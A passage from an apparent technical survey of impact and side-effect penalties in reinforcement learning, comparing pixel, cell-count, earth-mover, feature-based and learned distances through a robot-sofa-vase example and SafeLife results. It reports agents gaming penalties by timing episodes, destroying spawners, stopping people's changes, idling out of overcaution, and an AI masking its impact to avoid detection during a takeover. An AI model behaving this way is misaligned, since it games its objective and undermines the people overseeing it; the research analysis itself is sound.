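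An agent that can choose when the episode ends can escape most of the penalty by waiting. Suppose the robot has delivered the box and collected its reward, but has broken the vase, and the penalty λ · d(final) is 10 before discounting. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is about 3.5 if the episode ends at step 10, 1.2 at step 20, and 0.05 at step 50. The robot has no incentive to wait if the reward also arrives at the end and is larger than the penalty, because waiting then reduces the reward by more than it reduces the penalty.

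A penalty applied at every step can have the opposite effect. *IncentRL* (2026) discusses a penalty that grows with the agent's distance from its target and never falls to zero, and points out that a constant penalty per step can favour ending the episode early. A robot that had broken the vase would then have a reason to rush the rest of its work.

Fixing the length of the episode removes both incentives. If every episode lasts 20 steps and γ is 0.9, the final-impact penalty shrinks to about 12% of its undiscounted value, whatever the robot does, and the designer can compensate by multiplying λ by about 8.2. Alternatively, the designer can use no discounting.

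### A bound on the loss

To study the distance without these timing effects, suppose the agent receives a single undiscounted penalty of λ times the final distance. Let D be the right distance and D + e the distance the designer used. The error e is positive when the designer's measure overstates an outcome's distance from the baseline and negative when it understates it. A policy's *true score* is its task reward minus λD. The agent instead maximises the true score minus λe.

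Let A be the policy with the best true score and B the policy the agent chooses. Since the agent chose B, B does at least as well as A by the agent's own measure:

true score of B − λ · e(B) ≥ true score of A − λ · e(A)

Rearranging gives

true score of A − true score of B ≤ λ · (e(A) − e(B)).

The left side is the loss from using the wrong distance. The right side can never exceed λ times the largest error minus the smallest error, so

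loss ≤ λ · (largest e − smallest e).

This simple bound holds for any set of policies. If outcomes are random, e is the average error of each policy.

Only the differences between the errors matter, not their absolute size. If a flickering lamp adds 1,000 changed pixels to every outcome, including the one where the robot does nothing, the largest and smallest errors are equal and the loss is zero. *A general framework for reward function distances* similarly notes that two reward functions can have the same best policies and still be far apart numerically. But a common error cancels only if the agent incurs all of it whatever it does. If the final-impact penalty is discounted and the robot chooses when to stop, the extra 1,000 pixels give it one more reason to finish late.

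The same algebra gives an exact condition for the right policy to survive. A remains a best choice when, for every alternative policy P,

λ · (e(A) − e(P)) ≤ true score of A − true score of P.

For the right policy to remain optimal, the designer's measure can overestimate its distance, relative to an alternative's, by no more than the right policy's lead over that alternative. This condition applies to one task with known scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) addresses reward functions more generally and characterises every change to them that preserves the best policies in a task.

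### The bound and the sofa

In the sofa-and-vase calculation, the pixel distance rated the moved sofa at 20,000. If the right value is 10 and the vase's 400 is correct, the errors are:

| Policy | Right distance | Pixel distance | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver with care | 10 | 20,000 | 19,990 |
| Deliver without care | 410 | 20,400 | 19,990 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is therefore 19,990λ. At λ = 0.003, a weight at which the right distance would make the robot deliver carefully, the bound on the loss is about 60. This is correct but too loose to be of much use. The careful delivery has a true score of 8.97 and the worst of the three policies, doing nothing, has a true score of 0, so the robot could lose at most 8.97.

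The bound is informative only when it falls below 9, which requires λ to be below about 0.00045. At such weights the penalty is too weak to protect the vase even with the right distance, because the robot does better by avoiding the vase only when λ exceeds 0.0025.

A proof that uses only the range of the errors cannot tighten the general bound of 19,990λ, because the robot can lose that much. Just above λ = 0.00049, the robot stops delivering and does nothing, so it loses the entire best true score at that weight, which is about 9.8. The bound at that weight is also about 9.8.

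In the table, the pixel distance has the same error for both deliveries, so it compares them correctly with each other. It has no error for doing nothing, so it overrates doing nothing relative to either delivery. At λ = 0.003, the careful delivery leads doing nothing by 8.97, so the exact condition allows the distance to overrate doing nothing by up to 2,990. The pixel distance overrates it by nearly seven times that amount.

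If the sofa moves only on the careful route, the error is still 19,990 for that route but is now zero for the careless one. At λ = 0.003 the robot takes the careless route and breaks the vase, yet its true score is 8.8 instead of 8.97, a loss of only 0.17. A small loss in score is reassuring only if λ and the right distance together penalize the harm heavily enough, and here they deduct 1.2 points for a broken vase.

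### Keeping the errors small

The worst errors raise the penalty for acting but not for doing nothing, and a common way of writing penalties encourages such errors. *RLVP* advises designers to penalise what an agent does and never what it fails to do. Doing nothing then always carries no penalty, so every overestimate makes acting look worse by comparison. To counter this, the paper recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good behaviour, and including examples of that behaviour in training so that the agent can discover it. In its tests, only the full method, which also phased the added signals down over time, consistently combined high task success with almost no violations. The delivery robot could earn such a credit for going round the vase, but it would move only if the credit outweighed the pixel penalty on the sofa.

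A designer can also limit how much any one change adds to the penalty. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen parts of their environment and penalises changes to the rest, measured from the starting state. It divides each variable's change by the largest change possible for that variable, so the penalty for each lies between 0 and λ.

Suppose the designer scales the sofa and the vase in this way and adds the results, and the robot pushes the sofa as far as it will go. Both changes then count as 1. The right value for the sofa on this scale is 0.025, so the spread of the errors is 0.975. At λ = 1.5 the bound is about 1.5, while careful delivery has a true score of 8.96. The bound is small enough to rule out doing nothing, and the robot delivers carefully and loses nothing.

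The cap prevents large overestimates but not large underestimates. If the right distance for a changed digit on a medicine label is 1,000 on this scale, a measure capped at 1 underestimates it by at least 999. The bound is then as loose as it was for the sofa, and the agent may change the label for a very small reward.

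## Distances that count changed pixels or cells

A greyscale camera image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. The crudest distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ. The robot with the sofa and the vase has used this distance so far. Two other distances take account of how much each pixel changes. One adds up the absolute differences in brightness, and the other adds up their squares. Dividing the sum of squares by the number of pixels gives the mean squared error.

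Suppose the camera takes images of 640 by 480 pixels, or 307,200 pixels. Moving the sofa changes 20,000 of them by 150 each, because the sofa has a brightness of 50 and the wall behind it has a brightness of 200. Switching on a lamp makes every pixel brighter by 10.

| Rule | Sofa moved | Lamp switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 20,000 | 307,200 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 3,000,000 | 3,072,000 |
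| Sum of squared differences | 450,000,000 | 30,720,000 |

The lamp is a change about fifteen times larger than the sofa by a count of changed pixels, about equal to it by absolute differences, and about fifteen times smaller by squared differences. A designer could ignore any difference below 20, which would exclude the lamp from the distance, but it would also exclude a white vase that breaks in front of a white wall.

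All three rules depend on area, lighting and the position of the camera, and the two sums also depend on contrast. If someone nudges the camera so that the image shifts sideways by one pixel, almost every pixel may change in a room with patterned wallpaper, although nothing in the room has moved. Damage the camera can't see, such as damage behind the sofa or inside a drawer, adds nothing to the distance.

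All three are also symmetric, so mending a vase is penalized as much as breaking it. The sum of squares violates the triangle inequality, so darkening a wall in ten equal steps incurs a tenth of the penalty for darkening it in one step.

### Saturation

An object w pixels wide and h pixels high slides x pixels sideways across a plain background. It uncovers a strip x wide and h high on one side and covers a strip of the same size on the other, so 2xh pixels change. Once x reaches w, the old and new positions no longer overlap, and the count stays at 2wh however far the object moves.

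The sofa is 200 pixels wide and 100 high. Moving it 100 pixels sideways changes 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 pixels, and moving it 200 or more changes 40,000. If the robot drags the sofa out of the house, only the 20,000 pixels it used to cover change, so by this count removing the sofa is half as big a change as pushing it to the other end of the room.

Small objects reach their maximum pixel change after a much shorter move. Suppose the vase is 15 pixels wide and 20 high, and its shards cover another 100 pixels of floor. Breaking it changes the 300 pixels where it stood and the 100 under the shards, or 400 in all. Sliding it aside by 15 pixels or more changes 600. A robot would therefore receive a larger penalty for carrying the vase to a safe corner than for smashing it.

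### The seven cases in pixels

The counts below are rough estimates for an image in which a metre is 100 pixels long. The omelette takes three eggs.

| Change | Changed pixels | Where people would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | 30,000 | At or near zero |
| Sofa moved a metre | 20,000 | At or near zero |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | 100 | At or near zero |
| One vase broken | 400 | Clearly above zero |
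| A hundred vases broken | 40,000 | Far above one vase |
| Sofa moved a metre, blocking the fire exit | 20,000 | At the top |
| One digit changed on a medicine label | 0 or 1 | At the top |

Pixel counting handles repeated damage well. Breaking a hundred vases counts a hundred times as much as breaking one, provided that the vases and their shards don't overlap in the image. Breaking the eggs also counts less than breaking the vase, but only because eggs are small, so an omelette with fifteen eggs would count more than the vase.

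The curtains count 75 times as much as the vase, even without counting the daylight that brightens the rest of the room. Suppose a task requires opening the curtains, and sparing the vase on the way reduces the agent's reward by 1 point. By the condition derived earlier, the task would have to be worth more than 76 points for any penalty weight λ to work.

No λ can separate the two movements of the sofa, because they have the same count. On the label, the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 covers about one square millimetre, while the broken vase and its shards cover about 40,000. Moving the camera closer doesn't help, because it enlarges both by the same factor.

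### Robots that aim for a picture

Much of the evidence on pixel distance comes from image-goal reinforcement learning. The designer gives the agent a picture of the finished task and rewards it for making the camera image more like the picture. A pixel penalty with the starting-state baseline uses the same calculation, with the first image of the episode as the picture to match. These experiments test whether the distance shrinks as an agent approaches its goal, not whether people mind a change. However, a distance that fails this test also gives an agent poor guidance on restoring a room.

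*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) shows saturation clearly. It plots the pixel distance as a simulated ball travels round a wall to its goal. The distance stayed at about the same noisy level until the ball arrived after 4 seconds, as one would expect of a small object that doesn't yet overlap its target. It never fell to zero afterwards, because the images never matched exactly.

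In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a real robot arm to push a puck to the place shown in a picture. When their method measured the distance between learned summaries of the images, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 test runs. A rival method that used pixel error left it 14.9 cm away. That method also had to learn directly from raw images, so the choice of distance doesn't explain the whole gap. In a simulated version of the task, they changed only the distance, and the agent still learned faster with the learned distance.

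Pixel distance does better when the images are clean. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) compared it with two alternatives. One was the distance between summaries of the images produced by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The other was a classifier that had learned from many other tasks to recognise success from five example pictures.

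| Measure | Simulated rope: median error | Simulated navigation: success |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| Learned classifier | 0.27 | 77.8% |

In the rope task, which had a fixed background, pixel distance did about as well as the autoencoder. Xie and colleagues didn't expect this to carry over to real scenes, where pixel distance had done poorly with unfamiliar objects. In most of the rope tasks where the classifier led to poor results, the agent had found ways to score well on it without forming the right shape.

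Researchers have since moved mainly to learned distances. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common kinds, spatial and temporal, which both map the state and the goal into a learned space before computing the distance. Florensa and colleagues had already trained a temporal distance that approximates the number of time steps between two images. Some recent versions are symmetric, as in *Time-to-Goal* (2026), while others can depend on direction, as in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) and *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

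Replacing pixels with the output of a general-purpose encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, isn't enough by itself. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested such a distance on a task where a ball had to pass through a doorway. The distance could be small for positions just across the wall from the goal, and the planner reached the goal in 54% of 50 cases. After they adjusted the distance using the order of images along earlier routes, the planner succeeded in 98%. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path, successes rose from 4 to 22.

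### The SafeLife boards

The experiments so far use distance to reach a goal. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, tested a count of changed cells as a side-effect penalty. The grid worlds of *SafeLife 1.0* run on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step:

- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive
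- a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies
- every other cell stays as it is

The agent walks around the board and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns 3 points for each live cell it creates in a blue goal area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. It loses the points if its work is undone. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but they are often fragile, and removing one cell can make a whole pattern collapse or spread. Some boards also contain *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

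Each type of task has 100 test boards of 26 by 26 cells, and each agent played every board 10 times. On the creation and removal boards, the exit opens once the agent has done half of its task, so the agent can leave the most damaging parts undone.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained the agents with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm. During training, an agent lost λ whenever a cell changed from its starting value and regained λ when the cell returned to that value. Cells that held the agent or its goals were exempt. Without discounting, only the cells that differ at the end would count, as with the distance-impact penalties described earlier. But the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.97, so λ regained 20 steps after it was lost offset only 54% of the loss.

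### Results on still boards

On boards without spawners, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. This makes these boards the cleanest test of the cell count. In the table, "done" is the share of the task the agent completed, and "damage" is the harm to green patterns, from 0 to 1. The benchmark measures damage with a distance other than the cell count.

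| λ | Creation: done | Steps | Damage | Removal: done | Steps | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 569 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 87 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 566 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley judged λ = 1 a good trade-off for both tasks, though they called the safety performance "quite poor". Compared with no penalty, λ = 1 reduces damage by 40% on creation boards and 30% on removal boards, but the agents complete 13% and 8% less of their tasks, respectively, and their runs take much longer.

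Above λ = 1 the agents tend towards inaction. On creation boards, most runs at λ = 1.5 must have reached or come close to the limit of 1,000 steps. The work done and the damage both fall by 38% from λ = 1 to λ = 1.5, so the agent is less active but does just as much damage per unit of work. On removal boards, the damage per unit of work keeps falling, from 0.27 at λ = 1 to 0.19 at λ = 2, so the stronger penalty still makes the agent somewhat more careful.

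These differences are uncertain. At λ = 1, the creation damage averages 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.21 across runs. The results for each λ also come from a single trained agent, so luck in training could explain small differences, such as the rise from 0.49 to 0.53 between the last two rows. An agent that reaches the limit may have been too cautious or too unskilled to finish.

Without a penalty, the agents' side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents became more efficient but caused no fewer side effects.

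### Spawners and the walk to the exit

The penalty did much more harm on boards with spawners. On these boards, the benchmark also scores disturbance of the random yellow patterns. A score of about 0.1 means no disturbance, because two random patterns never match exactly.

| λ | Creation: done | Green damage | Yellow damage | Removal: done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
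| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On removal boards at λ = 0.5, the yellow damage was 0.91. The agent destroyed spawners to stop them from changing the board, and its average run grew from 131 steps to 988. The starting-state baseline encourages this interference, and any distance that registered the new cells would create the same incentive.

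Changing the baseline might not be enough if the distance still counts cells one by one. Suppose a spawner keeps a random 30 of the 100 cells around it alive. In the inaction baseline, a simulated spawner does the same with different random births. A given cell then differs between the two boards with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so about 42 cells differ if the agent leaves the spawner alone. If the agent destroys the spawner and clears the area, only about 31 cells differ, including the spawner. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to destroy the spawner only if both boards have the same random births, or if the distance compares average patterns instead of single boards.

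The navigation boards contain random yellow patterns and green patterns that oscillate, and the agent has only to reach the exit.

| λ | Runs that reached the exit | Steps | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 473 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

Even these mild penalties stopped nearly all runs from reaching the exit, and they didn't make the agents safer. The rise in damage is small compared with its standard deviation of almost 0.4, so it doesn't show that the penalty made the agents more destructive. At λ = 0.1, ten changed cells cancel the one point for the exit, and the patterns change that many cells on their own. The agents also had no memory and could get caught in loops when they met an obstacle, so the task was hard for them even without a penalty.

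Part of this failure must also come from the baseline, since the green and yellow patterns keep moving away from their starting state on their own. But the cell count would have been a poor measure of side effects with any baseline. A yellow pattern soon grows back after the agent walks through it, while a green one may never recover, yet both disturbances can change the same number of cells at the moment of contact.

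Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (October 2020) announced a public benchmark for other researchers' agents. By then, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) had applied attainable utility to SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead trained a separate safe agent and penalised the main agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the safe agent's. It reports that this worked about as well as penalties designed for each task.

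### The earth-mover distance

To score the damage, SafeLife uses an *earth-mover distance*, a measure that researchers had applied to image databases in the 1990s. One can imagine each live cell as a heap of earth. The distance is the lowest total cost of carrying the heaps from their places on one board to their places on the other. In SafeLife, carrying a cell r places costs

tanh(r/5),

where r counts horizontal and vertical steps, and tanh is a function that rises steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. If one board has more cells than the other, each extra cell costs 1.

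| Change to one cell | Cells that differ | Earth-mover distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 1 place | 2 | 0.20 |
| Moved 5 places | 2 | 0.76 |
| Moved 10 places | 2 | 0.96 |
| Created or destroyed | 1 | 1 |

Under a cell count, moving an object any distance is twice as bad as destroying it. Under the earth-mover distance, moving it one place is a fifth as bad as destroying it, and moving it a long way is almost as bad. The earth-mover distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so an agent can't lower the penalty by moving an object in small steps. Ten separate moves of one place add up to 1.97, compared with 0.96 for a single move of ten places.

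SafeLife uses this distance to compare average patterns. It continues the game for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, does the same for a board where the agent never acted, and records how often each cell is alive in each run. Two runs of the same random pattern then look nearly alike. The remaining difference is about 10% of the number of random cells. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so 4,000 steps would reduce it to about 5%.

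Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing. An agent trained on the same measure might score well only because it had learned the test. They also consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty on green cells alone, because the agent is supposed to learn for itself which patterns are hard to restore.

Someone could still use the same formula as a penalty elsewhere. Suppose the robot's room is a grid of half-metre cells, where the sofa fills a block of four by two and the vase fills one cell. If the robot moves the sofa a metre along its length, half of it still overlaps its old position. The lowest possible penalty for the other half is about 2.6 in total, for moving four cells between three and five places each. Breaking the vase destroys one cell, so the penalty is 1, or 2 if the shards count as a new kind of cell.

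Moving the sofa still counts as a bigger change than breaking the vase, but by a factor of at most 2.6 instead of 50. In the example where both deliveries move the sofa, if breaking the vase counts as 1, the robot now delivers carefully for any λ between 1 and about 3.5, whereas no λ worked with pixels. When only the careful route moves the sofa, the robot still breaks the vase or does nothing, because moving the sofa still wrongly counts as the bigger change.

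The penalty also depends on the size of the cells. With the same formula and one-centimetre cells, a metre is a hundred cells, and tanh has levelled off by that distance. The penalty is then about 10,000 for the sofa and about 400 for the vase and its shards, a ratio of 25, so most of the improvement disappears. A designer would have to choose the constant in the formula, here 5, to suit the distances that matter in the room.

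On the half-metre grid, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is still a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. Moving a vase to the next cell now has a penalty of 0.20, whereas with pixels it was penalised more than breaking the vase. The penalty for the curtains is still far too high, at about 12, if the cloth disappears from twelve cells in front of the window. The result for the eggs is worse than with pixels, because breaking three eggs has a penalty of 3 if each has a cell to itself, which is more than the penalty for breaking the vase. Moving the sofa has a penalty of 2.6 whether it ends up against an empty wall or across the fire exit. Changing a digit on the medicine label has no penalty, because it doesn't move, create or destroy a half-metre cell.

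## Distances between described features

A distance can compare descriptions instead of images. The designer lists *features* of the room, such as where the sofa stands, how many vases are broken and how warm the air is, and expresses each as a number. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the features and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, a simple distance between the state s and the baseline b is

d(s, b) = w₁|f₁(s) − f₁(b)| + w₂|f₂(s) − f₂(b)| + …

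Lighting and camera position don't affect a distance between described features, and damage inside a drawer counts if the description covers the drawer. But the designer has to decide which features to list, how to weight them, and how finely to measure them.

### Features, weights and fineness

The choice of units weights the features even when the designer sets every w to 1. Suppose the list has two features, the sofa's position in metres and the number of broken vases. Moving the sofa a metre and breaking the vase then both count as 1. If both deliveries move the sofa a metre, the robot delivers carefully at any λ between 1 and 9. If the designer measures in centimetres, moving the sofa counts as 100, and no λ makes the robot deliver carefully. Similarly, warming the room by 1°C counts as much as one broken vase if the designer uses Celsius, and as much as 1.8 broken vases if the designer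 uses Fahrenheit.

One way to make features comparable is to divide each by how much it usually varies. But if a sofa has barely moved in ten years, even a slight push would count as a very large change, and in a restaurant where glasses break every evening, breaking another would count for little. Some researchers instead infer each feature's weight from people.

The choice of features can hide a change or count it several times. The total mass in the room stays the same when the robot moves the sofa or breaks the vase, so a distance based only on mass is zero in both cases. The number of separate objects rises by 29 if the vase breaks into 30 shards. If the features include the positions of the sofa's four cushions as well as the sofa's own, pushing the sofa counts five times.

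When the designer rounds a feature's values, the penalty depends on how coarse the rounding is. If the description records only which two-metre stretch of wall the sofa stands against, a one-metre push changes the record about half the time. Whether the push is penalised therefore depends on where the sofa started.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a description of the world so broad that a powerful AI could not take over without changing some of the features described. They call this idea "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect a designer to need millions or billions of such variables.

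The answers for a possible world w form a list, V(w). Worlds with the same list belong to one *cell* and count as identical. Let X be the event that the AI gets switched on. The penalty compares the probability of each cell with the AI on and with it off, and takes the largest difference:

R = max over w of |P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given not X)|

The designer must leave out any variable too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but a whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to detect against normal variation. The variables don't need perfect definitions. The stock exchange figure could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even if that wire carries only noise in some worlds.

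When the cells are coarse, harmless details don't add to the penalty. For example, if the atoms that make up the US president sit slightly further to the left, no answer changes, so the penalty is zero. Armstrong had conceded in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, that the cells might group worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider virtually identical.

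A changed medicine label can kill a patient without affecting a coarse description of the world. The air pressure in Dhaka and the number of medicine bottles in the house stay the same. If the patient dies a week later, a national death count rounded to the nearest hundred will probably not change. Questions about this patient or the dose on this label would detect the difference, but questions that specific restore much of the detail that the coarse cells were supposed to remove. Armstrong and Levinstein were mainly trying to stop an AI from making sweeping changes to the world, which is a problem on a larger scale than one poisoned patient.

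R also poorly reflects the size of a change, and more questions would make this worse. If there are 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, each cell has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that takes control of 50 of the answers raises the probability of some cells to about 2⁻⁵⁰, but R is still less than one in a thousand trillion. In a fully predictable room, any changed answer takes one cell from certain to impossible, so R is 1 whether one vase breaks, a hundred break, or a sofa moves just far enough to cross a rounding boundary.

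Armstrong and Levinstein accept that "softer" versions of the formula could work. The earlier post considers adding up the differences over all cells, which gives almost 2 in the example with 100 questions. But the sum can't exceed 2, and controlling only ten answers already gives 1.998. A designer who wants the size of a change to count has to measure how far each answer moves, which again requires choosing units and weights.

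A commenter on the earlier post objected that the AI might deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back into the expected cell. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its utility lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1, so the designer needs a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for the nanotechnology but smaller than the utility gained for some useful act.

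Lindner and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI might do better by changing its own features to predict consequences more accurately. The designer would then have no control over how fine-grained those features are.

### Waste by the kilogram

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where a penalty on the mass of waste causes harm because mass is a poor measure of danger. Suppose one reaction earns 110 a day and releases 500 kg of harmless oxygen, while another earns 100 and releases 10 kg of poison. With no penalty, the AI system chooses the first reaction. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the totals are 110 − 500λ and 100 − 10λ, so a penalty added as a precaution makes the system release the poison if λ is between about 0.02 and 10. When λ reaches 10, the plant shuts down.

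Weighting each substance by its toxicity fixes this case. But in the example of Lindner and colleagues, some of the possible reactions are unknown, so the designer can't list every waste product beforehand and must choose a default weight for the rest. A default of zero leaves a new poison unpenalised. A high default makes the plant avoid new harmless products, which is overcaution again. The default also applies to improvements, so a penalty on change would discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

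### Listing the permitted changes

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), TurnTrout chose the cautious default and tried to make it workable. The post first criticizes a distance that needs no list of features, the total displacement of all particles. Random events throughout the universe would dominate that number, and it isn't tied to what happens on Earth. It is also symmetric, so breaking a vase and mending one receive the same penalty. And because it records only a total, an agent that cured cancer could keep its overall impact low by killing an equal number of people.

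The alternative, *whitelisting*, works on classes of object:

1. The agent divides what it observes into objects and gives each object a probability of belonging to each class, such as 95% vase and 5% shards.
2. After an action, it updates these probabilities. If the robot has knocked the vase over, they might now be 2% vase and 98% shards.
3. The penalty is proportional to the probability that has moved from one class to another, here 0.93, unless that change is on the list of permitted changes.

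The designer can build the list from videos of acceptable changes. Each change on the list has a direction, so the list can permit turning shards into a vase without permitting the reverse. Changes can also be chained, so if an egg may become a beaten egg and a beaten egg may become an omelette, an egg may become an omelette.

TurnTrout tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with noise in the agent's recognition of objects. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every level without a side effect, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The result is clear, but the object classes in these worlds already matched the harm to be avoided. A real robot would first have to recognise objects reliably and distinguish a vase that has left the camera's view from one that no longer exists.

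The post also lists ways the method fails. An agent could make a forbidden change so slowly that the method treats it as noise. If the agent came to regard a floor as a collection of tiles, prising them up would no longer change any object's class. The agents were also "clingy", meaning they tried to stop people from making unlisted changes, which is the interference described earlier. Erasing a hard drive with a strong magnet incurs no penalty because it is still a hard drive, and the medicine label example goes unpenalized for the same reason.

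TurnTrout considers an incomplete whitelist fairly safe because it leads to "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". This underestimates the risk if the list covers only some kinds of harm. For example, the robot might be able to clear its path either by cutting up an empty cardboard box, which is not on the list, or by pushing the sofa across the fire exit, which changes no object's class. With a large enough λ, it will block the exit to avoid the penalty for cutting up the box.

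### A score for displaced and broken objects

Researchers who train household robots have designed measures of the distance between states of a room by hand. In *Visual Room Rearrangement*, Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021) set up a task in which an agent explores a simulated room, leaves while the program moves, opens or closes some objects, and then has to restore the room. They record each object's position and rotation, how far open it is, the corners of its bounding box, and whether it is broken. They measure the distance between two states of an object with an "energy" between 0 and 1.

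For objects the agent can pick up, the energy depends on how much the old and new boxes overlap, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together.

| State of the object | Energy |
|---|---|
| Overlap of 0.5 or more | 0 |
| Overlap of 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Boxes touching, with no overlap | 0.5 |
| Gap of 1 metre | 0.75 |
| Gap of 2 metres or more | 1 |
| Broken | 1 |

An object that opens but can't be picked up, such as a fridge, has an energy of 0 if its openness changes by at most a fifth of its range, and 1 otherwise. A sofa can't be opened or picked up, so the formula doesn't define an energy for it. Under the pick-up rule, a two-metre sofa pushed one metre along its length would have an overlap of a third and an energy of about 0.08.

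As a side-effect penalty, this would work much better than pixels. Breaking the vase counts as 1, twelve times as much as moving the sofa. When both deliveries move the sofa, careful delivery scores highest for any λ between 1 and 108. When only the careful route moves it, careful delivery still scores highest for λ between about 1.1 and 108, whereas pixels and half-metre cells left no usable λ. But the direction of the push matters more than it should. If the sofa is 80 centimetres deep and the robot pushes it a metre forwards, the boxes no longer overlap and the energy jumps to 0.55.

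Several details that are harmless in the benchmark would cause problems in a penalty. Carrying a vase to a safe shelf more than two metres away counts as much as smashing it. A vase that was already broken has an energy of 1 even when compared with itself, so mending it makes no difference. An overlap of 0.5 counts as no change, so the robot can push the two-metre sofa up to 66 centimetres at a time without penalty. With the stepwise baseline, it could repeat these pushes to move the sofa any distance.

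Weihs and colleagues built on a framework from *Rearrangement* (2020), in which Batra, Chang and colleagues advise against averaging distances. They prefer a pass-or-fail test for each object, with its own tolerance. For example, a book may go anywhere on the table, but a flower has to go into a narrow vase. They would also give a robot a score of zero if it fails a "do no harm" test on everything outside its task. The simplest such test forbids moving any other object, which makes the rule itself overcautious. They suggest tuning the test for each object, since some moves may not matter, or measuring the forces on objects instead of their positions, though somebody would still have to decide which moves matter.

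Some scores still use only position. *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (2026) adds up the straight-line distances between pieces of furniture and their targets, and compares the total at the end with the total at the start. A penalty based only on position would be zero for a vase that broke without moving.

### Features that a network learns

A designer can take the features from an encoder instead of writing them by hand, and measure the distance between the encoder's outputs for two images. To train an encoder, engineers give it an artificial task and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its score. DINOv2 learned largely by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learned to fill in hidden patches of an image.

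These training tasks determine which inputs an encoder gives similar outputs. If the training captions only mention "a bottle of pills", the encoder can match them perfectly while giving almost the same output for 10-milligram and 70-milligram pills. None of the tasks involves judging which changes people would object to.

Even if an encoder's output contains the right information, the distance may barely depend on it. Suppose the output is two numbers. The first is the brightness of the room multiplied by 100, and the second is 0.01 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is whole. The second number shows whether the vase is broken, but a slight change in the light moves the output much further than breaking the vase does. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. It also reports that distances computed from the outputs of two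 encoders reflected the state of a task poorly, even though simple regression models could recover most of that state from the same outputs.

Researchers disagree about how poorly distance in a model's output tracks distance in the task. For LeWorldModel, an earlier study reported a rank correlation of only 0.13 between the two on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, and concluded that the state of the task barely affected the output. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tested this by redrawing 4,000 scenes with one thing changed in each. Moving the block by 16 pixels shifted the output by 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels shifted it by 88%. Larger moves added little. The low correlation is compatible with a distance that rises steeply and then saturates, much as a pixel count does. Such a distance is useful for steering a block over the last few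 centimetres. In a penalty, it would make an agent very overcautious, because nudging one object would count for more than half as much as replacing the entire scene.

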